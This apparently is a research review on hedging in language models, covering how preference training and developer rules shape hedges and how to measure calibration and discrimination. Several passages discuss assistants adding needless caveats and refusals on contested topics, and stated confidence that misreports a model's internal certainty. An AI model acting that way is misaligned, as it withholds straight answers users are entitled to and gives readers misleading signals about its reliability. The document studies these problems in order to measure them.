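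The word "you" can be ambiguous in questions about a model's experience. When Kaiser and Enderby asked about senses such as touch and smell, GPT-OSS 20B gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.56 when asked about itself and 0.04 when asked about language models. Its reasoning suggested that it often took "you" to mean the user. Naming the model in the question would avoid this ambiguity.

Counting hedges isn't enough to show whether a model's hedging is scripted. Researchers could also vary the evidence in the question, for example by telling the model that a study had confirmed its account of how it did a sum. A model that responds to evidence should then express more confidence in that account but remain uncertain about consciousness. If its answers on both topics still include the disclaimer that it can't verify its introspection, the hedge looks like a stock phrase.

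These comparisons measure only what the model says, so they could not reveal a concealed belief. Kaiser and Enderby propose combining their classifiers with Berg and colleagues' method of changing internal features. For models that hedge, the classifiers would also need examples of questions the model cannot answer, such as whether a coin the user tossed this morning landed heads. Researchers could then check whether the model's internal activity on "Are you conscious?" looks more like its activity on the coin question or on questions whose answers it knows.

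## How training produces hedging

Training can produce both a model's stock caveat about its introspection and its habit of writing "it seems" about laundry, though probably in different ways. A developer can reward a style of writing on every subject, or train a model specifically on how to discuss one subject.

### How a preference becomes a habit

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it on preferences. The developer collects several answers to each prompt, and human raters or an LLM judge choose the better ones. A separate reward model then learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

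P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

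None of these steps records why a judge preferred an answer. Suppose a judge picks "There appears to be a dog on the sofa" over "There is a dog on the sofa", then makes similar choices for photos of streets, kitchens and beaches. The preferred answers cover different subjects but all contain hedges, so training makes hedging more likely for any photo, and perhaps for questions about ibuprofen too. The same can happen if the judge preferred the hedged answers for another reason, such as their accuracy.

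Assistants seem to learn ways of writing that they use whatever the question. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven assistants 40 varied prompts and banned something trivial, such as commas. The answers became 14% to 48% less comprehensive, as rated by an LLM judge. The bans had only small and inconsistent effects on versions of three of the models that hadn't had assistant training. The experiment didn't count hedges, but it suggests that assistant training makes what a model can readily say depend on a particular style.

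### A judge that favours "appears to be"

The most direct evidence that preference training can spread hedging comes from *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, a November 2026 study of models that answer questions about images. The researchers reworded 96 answers from a small open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, without changing the claims. They changed "there is" to "there appears to be", added an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image", and ended with a filler sentence.

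Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the altered answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on averages of a little over 2. They also flagged fewer of them for invented details, but only by one to three answers. The researchers made all three kinds of change together, so something other than the hedges may have raised the scores.

The researchers then examined an existing set of preferences based on ratings by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. Among pairs of answers similar in length, the preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794. The share of answers with at least one hedge differed less, at 60.6% for preferred answers and 55.5% for rejected ones. After they trained LLaVA on these preferences with DPO, hedging became far more common on three tests.

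| Test | Answers with a hedge, before → after | Total hedges, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 79% → 98% | 1,413 → 3,075 |
| Object HalBench | 77% → 100% | 441 → 1,046 |
| MMHal-Bench | 11% → 55% | 20 → 142 |

The ratings leaned moderately toward hedging, but hedging became nearly universal on two of the tests. On those two, the totals are more informative than the percentages, which had little room to rise.

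The judge's taste may not have caused the whole increase. The totals aren't adjusted for length, so longer answers could explain part of it. The researchers also trained copies of LLaVA on preferences that don't favour hedging, which they created by choosing the answers that the image supported best. These copies would be a useful control, because if hedging rose in them too, something other than the judge's taste must have contributed. But the researchers reported how often these copies invented objects, not how often they hedged.

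All three tests also use images, and "appears to be" is a natural way to describe what is in an image. The results show a habit that extends to new questions about pictures, but they don't show whether it extends to other topics, such as medicine or laundry.

The extra hedges did little to make up for errors, since "There appears to be a bottle" is still wrong if there is no bottle. On Object HalBench, the share of answers naming an object that wasn't in the picture fell from 52.7% to 43.7% after training on the judge's preferences, and to 18.7% after training on the image-based ones. On AMBER, though, the model trained on image-based preferences also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there.

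### Raters who marked down doubt

Zhou and colleagues found the opposite pressure in their study of models from 2023. They gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" −1.86. By the formula above, a plain opening with an average score would beat an average hedged one more than 99% of the time. (The openings stopped before naming a city, so complete answers might have scored differently.)

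The human choices behind that reward model were much less lopsided. Hedging language appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Confident language was also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters were biased against doubt rather than in favour of confidence. Unlike the experiment with altered image descriptions, this comparison didn't hold the content fixed, so some of the hedged answers may have lost because their content was worse.

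The models changed in the direction these scores would predict. When prompts asked for signs of confidence, versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 without preference training tended to use more hedges than confident phrases, while confident phrases tended to outnumber hedges in versions with preference training.

Later work is mixed. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 survey, training for helpfulness helps make models overconfident. The survey opens with a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which ChatGPT misidentified the sources of news excerpts 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. The image study found judges that favoured a more hedged style, but the language models that Kharchenko and colleagues used as job interviewers gave hedged answers lower marks.

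The task may explain some of this disagreement, since expressing doubt is more appropriate when describing a blurry photo than in a job interview. The type of rater may also matter, because Zhou and colleagues studied choices by people, while the image preferences came from a model. If these explanations are right, preference training has no built-in tendency to increase or reduce hedging, and its effect depends on the prompts and raters a developer uses.

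User complaints also influence how much assistants hedge. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. OpenAI gives no figures. It also names no particular topic, so it presumably meant the change to apply to answers in general.

### Short answers and cautious answers

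Training a model to be brief could remove hedges along with other words. Han's study of Korean answers shows how hard it is to separate brevity from the loss of hedges. Han trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on answers to the same 519 prompts, varying only the form of the answers. Han then tested each copy on 8,139 questions about people from different social groups. The questions gave too little information for an answer, so the correct choice was always "unknown". The original model picked a person or group 18.6% of the time.

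The table shows how much this share changed, in percentage points, when Han trained each version three times.

| Answers used for training | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with hedges | −1.4, −1.6, −1.6 | −1.5 |
| The same answers cut short, with fewer hedges | −0.6, 0.0, −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Rewritten in a short, plain style | +1.3, +0.5, +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Short, with hedges kept | −0.6, +1.7, −2.5 | −0.5 |

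Choosing "unknown" is a kind of caution related to hedging, but not the same thing. Models trained on the long answers became slightly more cautious than those trained on the rewritten ones, and the 2.3-point gap was too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

Either the length or the missing hedges could explain that gap. Han shortened the long answers to test length alone, but this also reduced the share containing a hedge from 51.5% to 23.5%. The original answers tended to start with a definite claim and add qualifications later, so cutting off the end removed the qualifications. Training on the shortened answers also didn't make the model brief, since its own answers still ran to about 1,300 characters.

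Han therefore built short answers that kept their hedges. Models trained on these should have behaved like those trained on the rewritten answers if brevity reduced caution, and stayed close to those trained on long answers if the loss of hedges did. The results of the three runs differed too much to support either explanation. The short answers with hedges were also more likely than the rewritten ones to end with a question (15.2% against 3.1%), because a 150-character answer that asks for clarification has little room for anything else.

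The experiment does not separate the effects of length and caution. Its results also suggest that studies that train a model only once may be unreliable, since one of these runs alone would have suggested that short, hedged examples make a model less cautious, and another that they make it more cautious.

### Examples about one subject

Han also trained the short-answer model on a single subject, investment. Han first instructed a model to write investment answers with the risk warnings that Korean industry rules call for, and kept the answers that passed an automatic check. Han then trained the short-answer model on 1,076 of these answers without the instruction, so that it would learn to add the warnings unprompted.

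On test questions about investments, the original model included 27.6% of the expected warnings, the short-answer model 6.1%, and the model with the extra training 94.5%. As with Han's other results on investment warnings, nobody can now confirm which version produced which answers. The increase after the extra training didn't come from longer answers, since the model with that training wrote a median of 620 characters when asked for 800, while the original wrote 1,062.

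Training on one subject can change a model's answers on others. Training on cautious investment answers raised the share of "unknown" answers to the questions about social groups from 80.1% to 87.8%. Han did this training only once, but the shift is much larger than the differences between the three short-answer runs. Nothing in cautious investment answers indicates that the caution should stop at investments, so a developer would probably need to include plain answers on other subjects to confine it.

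Later training can also weaken what a model has learned about a subject. One model included 94.5% of the expected investment warnings before it was trained against stereotyped answers and 89.3% afterward.

Anthropic has published some of the political traits it trains into Claude. In what it calls character training, it rewards responses that come closer to written descriptions of how Claude should behave, and these have included political traits since early 2024. Under one trait, Claude is generally happy to share its views, but on controversial subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration it should discuss different perspectives "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". If training on this trait works as written, hedging should vary by topic, with more balancing caveats in politics than elsewhere.

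Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of Claude with and without these traits, and in its political test it also used a system prompt to instruct Claude to be balanced. The traits seem to affect some models differently. In Triedman and Shmatikov's test, Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a side on gun control or abortion, while Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely refused on any issue. Both models came out after Anthropic started using the traits.

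### Tracing a hedge to its training data

Anthropic looked for the training examples responsible for Claude's hedges about its own experience. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview says Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate how much more or less likely an output would have been if a given training example had counted for more. The simplest version compares how each example would change the model's internal settings with the change that would make the output more likely. Examples that push the settings in the same direction as that change get a high score. This avoids retraining the model without each example.

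Anthropic applied the method to statements such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". The method often retrieved character training data, particularly data about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. Anthropic found this unsurprising because various stages of Claude's training use its constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The constitution describes Claude's moral status as uncertain and allows Claude to acknowledge uncertainty about consciousness.

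The method also retrieved more ordinary material, including examples of models explaining their capabilities. Anthropic took this variety as a sign that Claude wasn't only reciting a script. The company still wants to avoid directly training Claude to make such statements.

This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between a policy and a model's answers, but the card doesn't include retrieval rates or a comparison with other outputs. Character data might rank just as highly for Claude's confident statements about itself, or for its doubts about honeybees. Examples about AI consciousness might score highly partly because they share a subject and vocabulary with the hedges. Training a smaller model with and without those examples would be a more direct test.

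Eleos AI Research interviewed two earlier versions of the model for the same card and found that the model's statements about itself closely matched the constitution. But when interviewers pressed it on whether it was conscious, it usually gave a qualified yes. Training on uncertainty had apparently given it a usual answer but had not determined what it would say under pressure.

### What developers' rules ask for

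OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to admit uncertainty in general, and both add rules for particular subjects. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for model behavior, lists expressing uncertainty as one of several ways to reduce the harm from mistakes. That reason applies to any subject, whether the question is about capital cities or painkillers.

More specific rules can have more authority than general ones. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of the February 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the lowest level of authority. The rule against giving regulated advice, which covers fields such as medicine and law, is at the higher developer level. A user who asks for a straight answer could therefore override the general rule more easily than the one about regulated advice.

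In December 2025, OpenAI added a rule that calls for a disclaimer when a teenager shows credible signs of being at risk. The assistant should then make clear that AI can't replace real-world care. In August 2026, OpenAI added a more general section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records another revision of the document on October 29, 2026.

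In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated about its confidence and treats needless caveats as a fault of overcautious assistants. Both companies' rules allow for uncertainty about AI consciousness. An assistant that followed either company's rules would have some general readiness to admit doubt and would be more cautious on certain subjects.

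Published rules are evidence of what a developer intends, not of what its models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a framework for how models "should behave". A model's behaviour can differ from what its developer intends, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's denials of experience. Researchers could check whether behaviour changed at the same time as a rule by comparing a model's answers before and after, both on the relevant subject and on matched neutral questions. It would be harder to show that the rule caused the change, because developers often alter the training data and the judges in the same release.

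## What hedging comparisons show about calibration

A hedging rate can't show whether a model is calibrated, because it doesn't include which answers were wrong. If a model hedges more about painkillers than about laundry, the extra hedges, such as "probably", may be on its weaker answers or on good and bad answers alike.

### Calibration, discrimination and faithful calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level *c*:

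P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

The most common measure of the gap is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and find the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the differences, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i* and *N* is the total. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

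To measure the calibration of hedged text, researchers have to translate each hedge into a probability. In a survey that Liu and Cohan used to check their scoring, the median reader took "probably" to mean 70% and "highly likely" to mean 90%. Readers interpret hedges differently, so the expected calibration error (ECE) of hedged text depends partly on whose interpretation a study uses.

A model can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to find the errors.

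Discrimination is the ability to express more doubt on wrong answers than on right ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. When the only signal is whether an answer contains a hedge, the formula is simple:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (hedging rate on wrong answers − hedging rate on right answers)

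Faithful calibration compares a model's wording with the model's own confidence instead of with the truth. Researchers often estimate that confidence by sampling consistency, where they ask the same question many more times and check how often the new answers agree with the original. If a model answers "It's probably Nouakchott" and then names Nouakchott in 14 of 20 further answers, its estimated confidence is 14/20, or 0.7.

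A judge then rates how decisive the sentence sounds. Liu and Cohan's judge gave sentences with "probably" an average of 0.68, which is very close to 0.7. For a response with *L* sentences, the score is

*F* = 1 − (1 / *L*) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

The Nouakchott answer scores 0.98. If all 20 further answers had named Nouakchott, the score would be 0.68, because the hedge would understate the model's confidence. A model that named the wrong city every time, without a hedge, would score close to 1. It would be reporting its confidence faithfully and still be wrong. (*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses "faithfulness" differently, for a comparison with the truth.)

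A plain average of these scores would overrate a model whose confidence is usually high. Suppose a model never signals doubt, and its confidence is 1.0 on 90 questions and 0.2 on the other ten. Its average score is 0.92. Researchers therefore average within each level of confidence first and then across the levels, which lowers this model's score to 0.6.

### Two models with the same hedging rates

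Two hypothetical models, E and F, each answer 100 questions on a topic and 100 neutral questions. Both hedge on 60 topic questions and 20 neutral ones, and both answer 70 topic questions and 90 neutral ones correctly. Model E hedges every wrong answer, while Model F hedges at random within each set.

| | Model E, topic | Model F, topic | Model E, neutral | Model F, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
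| Hedged and right | 30 | 42 | 10 | 18 |
| Hedged and wrong | 30 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Unhedged and right | 40 | 28 | 80 | 72 |
| Unhedged and wrong | 0 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Accuracy of hedged answers | 50% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy of unhedged answers | 100% | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The topic effect is 40 percentage points for both Model E and Model F, so comparing their hedging doesn't distinguish them. A user would quickly notice a difference, though, because Model E's unhedged answers are always right, while 12 of Model F's 40 unhedged answers on the topic are wrong.

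If readers assume a hedged answer has a 50% chance of being right and an unhedged one is certain to be right, Model E's ECE is 0 on both sets of questions. Model F's is 0.24 on the topic and 0.16 on the neutral questions. If readers learned to ignore Model F's hedges and give each of its topic answers a 70% chance of being right, its ECE on the topic would fall to 0, but its hedges would still be useless for finding errors.

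Pooling the two sets can make Model F look better than it is. Over all 200 questions, 75% of its hedged answers are right, compared with 83% of its unhedged ones. This gap exists only because Model F hedges more on the harder set. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure, without drawing on its own uncertainty. Such a rule can produce fairly good pooled results, but it doesn't help a patient who asks only medical questions. Researchers therefore need to measure discrimination within each topic.

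### What the rates can still show

A model may be justified in hedging more on a topic when the topic is harder. Model E hedges three times as often on the topic as on the neutral questions, but it also makes three times as many errors there. Matching the two sets of questions for difficulty rules out difficulty as the reason for any extra hedging.

A model that hedges habitually can also discriminate well between its right and wrong answers. Model E hedges a fifth of its neutral answers and still has an AUROC of 0.94 on them. A model could hedge every answer and discriminate perfectly, by writing "I think" when it was right and "I'm really not sure, but maybe" when it was wrong. Its hedging rate would be 100% on every topic, because both phrases count equally as hedges.

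If a study reports accuracy as well as hedging, the two totals set some limits, even when nobody knows which answers were hedged. Let *h* be the share of answers with a hedge and *e* the share that are wrong. Then

share hedged and right ≥ *h* − *e*

share unhedged and wrong ≥ *e* − *h*

These limits can be informative when the error rate and the hedging rate are far apart. In the Columbia Journalism Review's test, ChatGPT was wrong in 67% of its responses and hedged in 7.5%, so at least 59.5% were wrong and unhedged, even if every hedged response was wrong.

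By the same reasoning, a comparison matched for accuracy can show that a model hedges more right answers on the topic than on the controls. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 questions right in each set, and hedges on 60 of the topic questions and 20 of the controls. It must have hedged at least 50 right answers on the topic and at most 20 on the controls. That is a difference of at least 30, which the number of errors can't explain because it is the same in both sets. At most one in six of the hedged topic answers is wrong, whereas up to half of the hedged control answers could be.

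That extra caution could still be sensible, because errors on some topics do more harm. Suppose that a hedge prevents the harm from a wrong answer but is a nuisance on a right one, and that the harm is *m* times as bad as the nuisance. If the chance of error is *p*, hedging is worthwhile when *p* × *m* is greater than 1 − *p*, or

*p* > 1 / (1 + *m*)

When an unhedged error is nine times as bad as a needless hedge, the model should hedge if its chance of error is above 10%. When it is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%. A model that was equally sure of its answers about painkillers and laundry would have good reason to hedge more about painkillers, because an error there can do more harm.

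High stakes are a better reason to add caveats and referrals than to add words like "probably". A model that is 98% sure and writes "it's probably safe" understates its confidence. "Yes, it's safe, unless you have a stomach ulcer" gives the useful warning without understating the model's confidence.

### Questions without an answer key

Nobody can measure the accuracy of answers to "Should social media be regulated?", so there is nothing to calibrate them against. Yona and colleagues exclude contested claims from their argument, which covers only factual questions with clear answers. A study of political hedging can show that a model brings in opposing views more often on abortion than on gardening, but it can't show that the model is underconfident about abortion.

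Disclaimers and content warnings are also hard to assess for calibration because they don't express a level of confidence in the answer. "I'm not a doctor" is true of an assistant whether its advice is good or bad, and a content warning on a translated court ruling isn't a claim about the facts. Researchers can still test discrimination, meaning whether disclaimers are more common on answers that turn out to be wrong or harmful.

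Sampling consistency can be measured without an answer key, but it shows only that a response is stable. A model trained to present both sides of a dispute may do so in all 20 further answers, which would give a confidence of 1.0 to a response that takes no position. A model that always says it can't verify its own introspection would also get 1.0 for that response.

Researchers can check some of the claims in an answer to a contested question. Whether a city should adopt rent control is a matter of opinion, but researchers can look up what happened to rents in a city that did and judge whether a model was right to hedge about it. Yona and colleagues also want models to convey why they are uncertain, for example by saying "It depends on what you meant by X" when a question is ambiguous and "I do not recall X" when they lack the knowledge. A hedging rate does not distinguish between these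 two kinds of uncertainty.

### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning

Models learn hedges from human writing, so they may copy the phrases without the doubt behind them. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, raised this possibility after an experiment in which they supplied the opening words of GPT-3's replies to trivia questions. The model answered 42% of the questions correctly after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". They also found that, in a large set of training text, expressions of uncertainty tended to accompany answers on question-and-answer websites, while expressions of certainty more often accompanied questions.

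A model could also use hedges in its own consistent way. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was 90% sure, readers would misunderstand it at first but could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan tested this idea in May 2026 with 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families. They used 11 datasets, including obscure facts about people and films, science exam questions and reading comprehension tests.

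They defined the marker internal confidence (MIC) of a phrase as the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses that phrase:

MIC = (1 / *S*) × Σ confidence(*s*)

The sum runs over the *S* sentences that contain the phrase. Liu and Cohan estimated the confidence in each sentence from its consistency with 20 further sampled responses. A language model judged whether each response agreed with the sentence (1), disagreed (0) or didn't address it (0.5). They calculated a separate MIC for each phrase, model and dataset, and treated the absence of any hedge as a phrase of its own.

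The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-32B.

| | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Spotting invented claims (HaluEval) | Science exams (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The model's estimated confidence was much higher when it wrote "possibly" about science than when it wrote "probably" about obscure facts. A study that compared these two subjects would count both words as hedges despite this difference.

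Liu and Cohan tested how well the phrases predict a model's confidence by taking the MICs from one part of a dataset and using them to predict confidence in sentences from another part. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When they used the MICs from one dataset to predict confidence on a different one, the error rose for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

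The phrases could still be useful if their order stayed the same across datasets, with "likely" always above "possibly". But for most models, the order became less consistent when Liu and Cohan removed the sentences with no hedge. The average correlation between rankings from different datasets fell for 11 of the 13 models, including from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. It barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B and rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B.

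For most of these models, then, whether a sentence had a hedge was more stably related to confidence than which hedge it had. This is mildly encouraging for studies that count only whether an answer contains a hedge. But unhedged sentences didn't always go with greater confidence. In GPT-5's science answers, the MIC was 0.74 for sentences without a hedge and 0.81 for those with "most likely".

The instructions probably affected these results. The paper says they asked for a marker when the model was uncertain, but the printed prompt asks for "only your hedged answer" without that condition. Qwen3-32B wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", although its estimated confidence was 1.00. A model that has to hedge will sometimes hedge an answer in which it has high confidence. The study therefore can't show how often these models hedge unprompted, or whether their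 unprompted hedges have more stable meanings.

The datasets also differ in subject, difficulty and format, any of which could have changed the meaning of "possibly". Difficulty probably contributed, because a phrase tended to have a higher MIC on datasets where the model was more accurate. For eight of the 13 models, that correlation was at least 0.60. Running the same analysis on medical and neutral questions matched for difficulty and format would show whether topic alone changes what a hedge means.

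### Stated confidence and internal signals

In most research on how well models express confidence, researchers ask the model for a number, such as "73%", instead of waiting for it to hedge. The results apply to hedging only indirectly, but they show how easily a model can do well on calibration and poorly on discrimination, or the reverse.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which tested four models, is the clearest case of calibration improving without discrimination. The models' stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27, which fell to between 0.005 and 0.032 when the researchers adjusted the confidence scores with a formula fitted to other questions. The adjustment didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence, so it couldn't improve discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from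 wrong ones. AUROC, which measures discrimination, was only 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for a measure based on the models' internal probabilities.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three kinds of confidence had almost the same ECE: 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for an internal measure and 0.043 for agreement between repeated answers. But agreement between answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, a difference that would not show up in a study that reported only ECE. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each level of confidence departs from overall accuracy, so it would be zero for Model F within either set.

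Accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration either. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a calibrated random baseline.

Some models seem to contain information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. On the same questions, simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation, having found that in the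 models it studied, the pattern of internal activity that tracks accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that tracks stated confidence. Adjusting the output to match the accuracy signal reduced the calibration error.

The internal information is also an imperfect guide to which answers are right. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%. They therefore prefer hedging to refusing, which would keep the information from the reader. But with an AUROC in this range, even a model that reported its doubts perfectly would hedge many right answers and state some wrong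 ones without a hedge.

When models are asked for their confidence can also matter. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked them before and after they answered. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC was 0.50 before answering and 0.79 after. The improvement on factual recall was modest. If hedges follow the same pattern, "I'm not sure, but" at the start of a solution may be less informative than a doubt expressed at the end.

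Terranova and colleagues did include hedges when they tested 23 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then hedges, then stated percentages. In a smaller test without answer options, hedges did slightly better than internal probabilities, but both were very poorly calibrated, with expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.49 and 0.54.

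Their results also show that whether assistant training helps or hurts calibration depends on what a study measures. Training generally made calibration worse but improved discrimination for internal probabilities and repeated answers, while it made calibration better for hedges and stated percentages.

A model can also start to sound more doubtful without becoming less confident. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* compared a version of Llama with a copy trained on long examples of step-by-step reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of the copy's reasoning was 0.46, down from 0.80 in the original, but its internal confidence was slightly higher on both measures, rising from 0.84 to 0.89 and from 0.74 to 0.79. The training had added hesitation and self-correction to the copy's style, so someone who only counted hedges would conclude that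 it had become much more cautious.

The same paper shows why one measure of internal confidence isn't enough. Across the reasoning steps it examined, decisiveness correlated at 0.45 with confidence based on token probabilities (the probabilities a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes), at 0.21 with a measure that also used the model's internal activity, and at 0.16 with sampling consistency. A researcher could call the same text fairly faithful or hardly faithful, depending on the measure.

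Calibration on one topic is also a poor guide to calibration on another. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* tested six older commercial models on 100 questions from each of several subjects and found that calibration differed drastically between subjects within the same model. So a good overall calibration score doesn't establish that a model's medical hedges are well placed.

### The same risk in different settings

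One experiment comes close to a matched neutral control for calibration, because it fixes the correct level of doubt in advance. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 risk estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and asked them to summarise each list with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They drew the lists from the same set of distributions for all six settings: floods, cancer, allergic reactions to a drug, gambling, restaurants and hikes to see the northern lights.

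Most models' calibration scores varied with the setting, such as restaurants or cancer, but no setting made all of them better or worse. Grouping the settings by how much was at stake revealed no consistent pattern either. If serious subjects made models more cautious, their choice of phrase should have shifted consistently with the stakes. GPT-5.4 was the best calibrated, scoring 0.96 out of 1 for describing how likely the event was, and its score hardly changed with the setting.

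The models did much worse at describing how certain the estimates themselves were. No model scored above 0.40 on the main measure, and all of them defaulted to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Using the statistical variance as the measure of uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.37 to 0.57, so the scoring method accounted for part of the weakness.

A model scores higher for putting the phrases in the right order and loses marks for phrases it never uses. A model that avoided "virtually certain" when discussing cancer would lose marks for what might be good judgement. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate poor calibration from appropriate caution. The models also had to choose a phrase, so the experiment can't show whether they would have hedged at all. Most of the models were small, so the results may reveal little about leading assistants.

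Researchers could use this design to study hedging. They could give a model the same evidence about a drug and about a garden fertiliser, ask for a short answer in its own words, and compare the doubt it expresses with the doubt the evidence supports.

### The minimum data for a claim about calibration

Each row of the table needs the data in the rows above it, except the last, which doesn't need an answer key.

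| Claim | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| The model hedges more on the topic | Hedging scores for the topic questions and matched neutral controls |
| Extra errors don't explain the difference | The model's accuracy on each set |
| The hedges help to identify wrong answers | A record of whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge |
| The wording is calibrated | The probability that readers attach to each phrase |
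| The wording matches the model's own confidence | Decisiveness ratings and an estimate of confidence for each answer, preferably from more than one method |

Any claim about discrimination needs at least the third row, which takes little extra work when the questions have known answers. Researchers need to publish four counts for each set: hedged and right, hedged and wrong, unhedged and right, and unhedged and wrong. They shouldn't report ECE alone, because a model that always gives the same confidence can have an ECE of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports AUROC for that reason.

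Graders should see the answers with the hedges removed. If they marked hedged answers down for their style, as the language models acting as job interviewers did, hedges would seem to predict errors better than they do.

The number of wrong answers usually limits the precision of the result. Model E hedged all ten of its errors on the neutral questions, but a 95% interval for that rate runs from about 69% to 100%. To estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 points, a study needs about 96 wrong answers. That takes around 320 questions if the model is right 70% of the time and 960 if it is right 90% of the time. If the model makes no errors on the neutral questions, a study can use them to detect needless hedging but not to test whether the model would hedge more when it is wrong.
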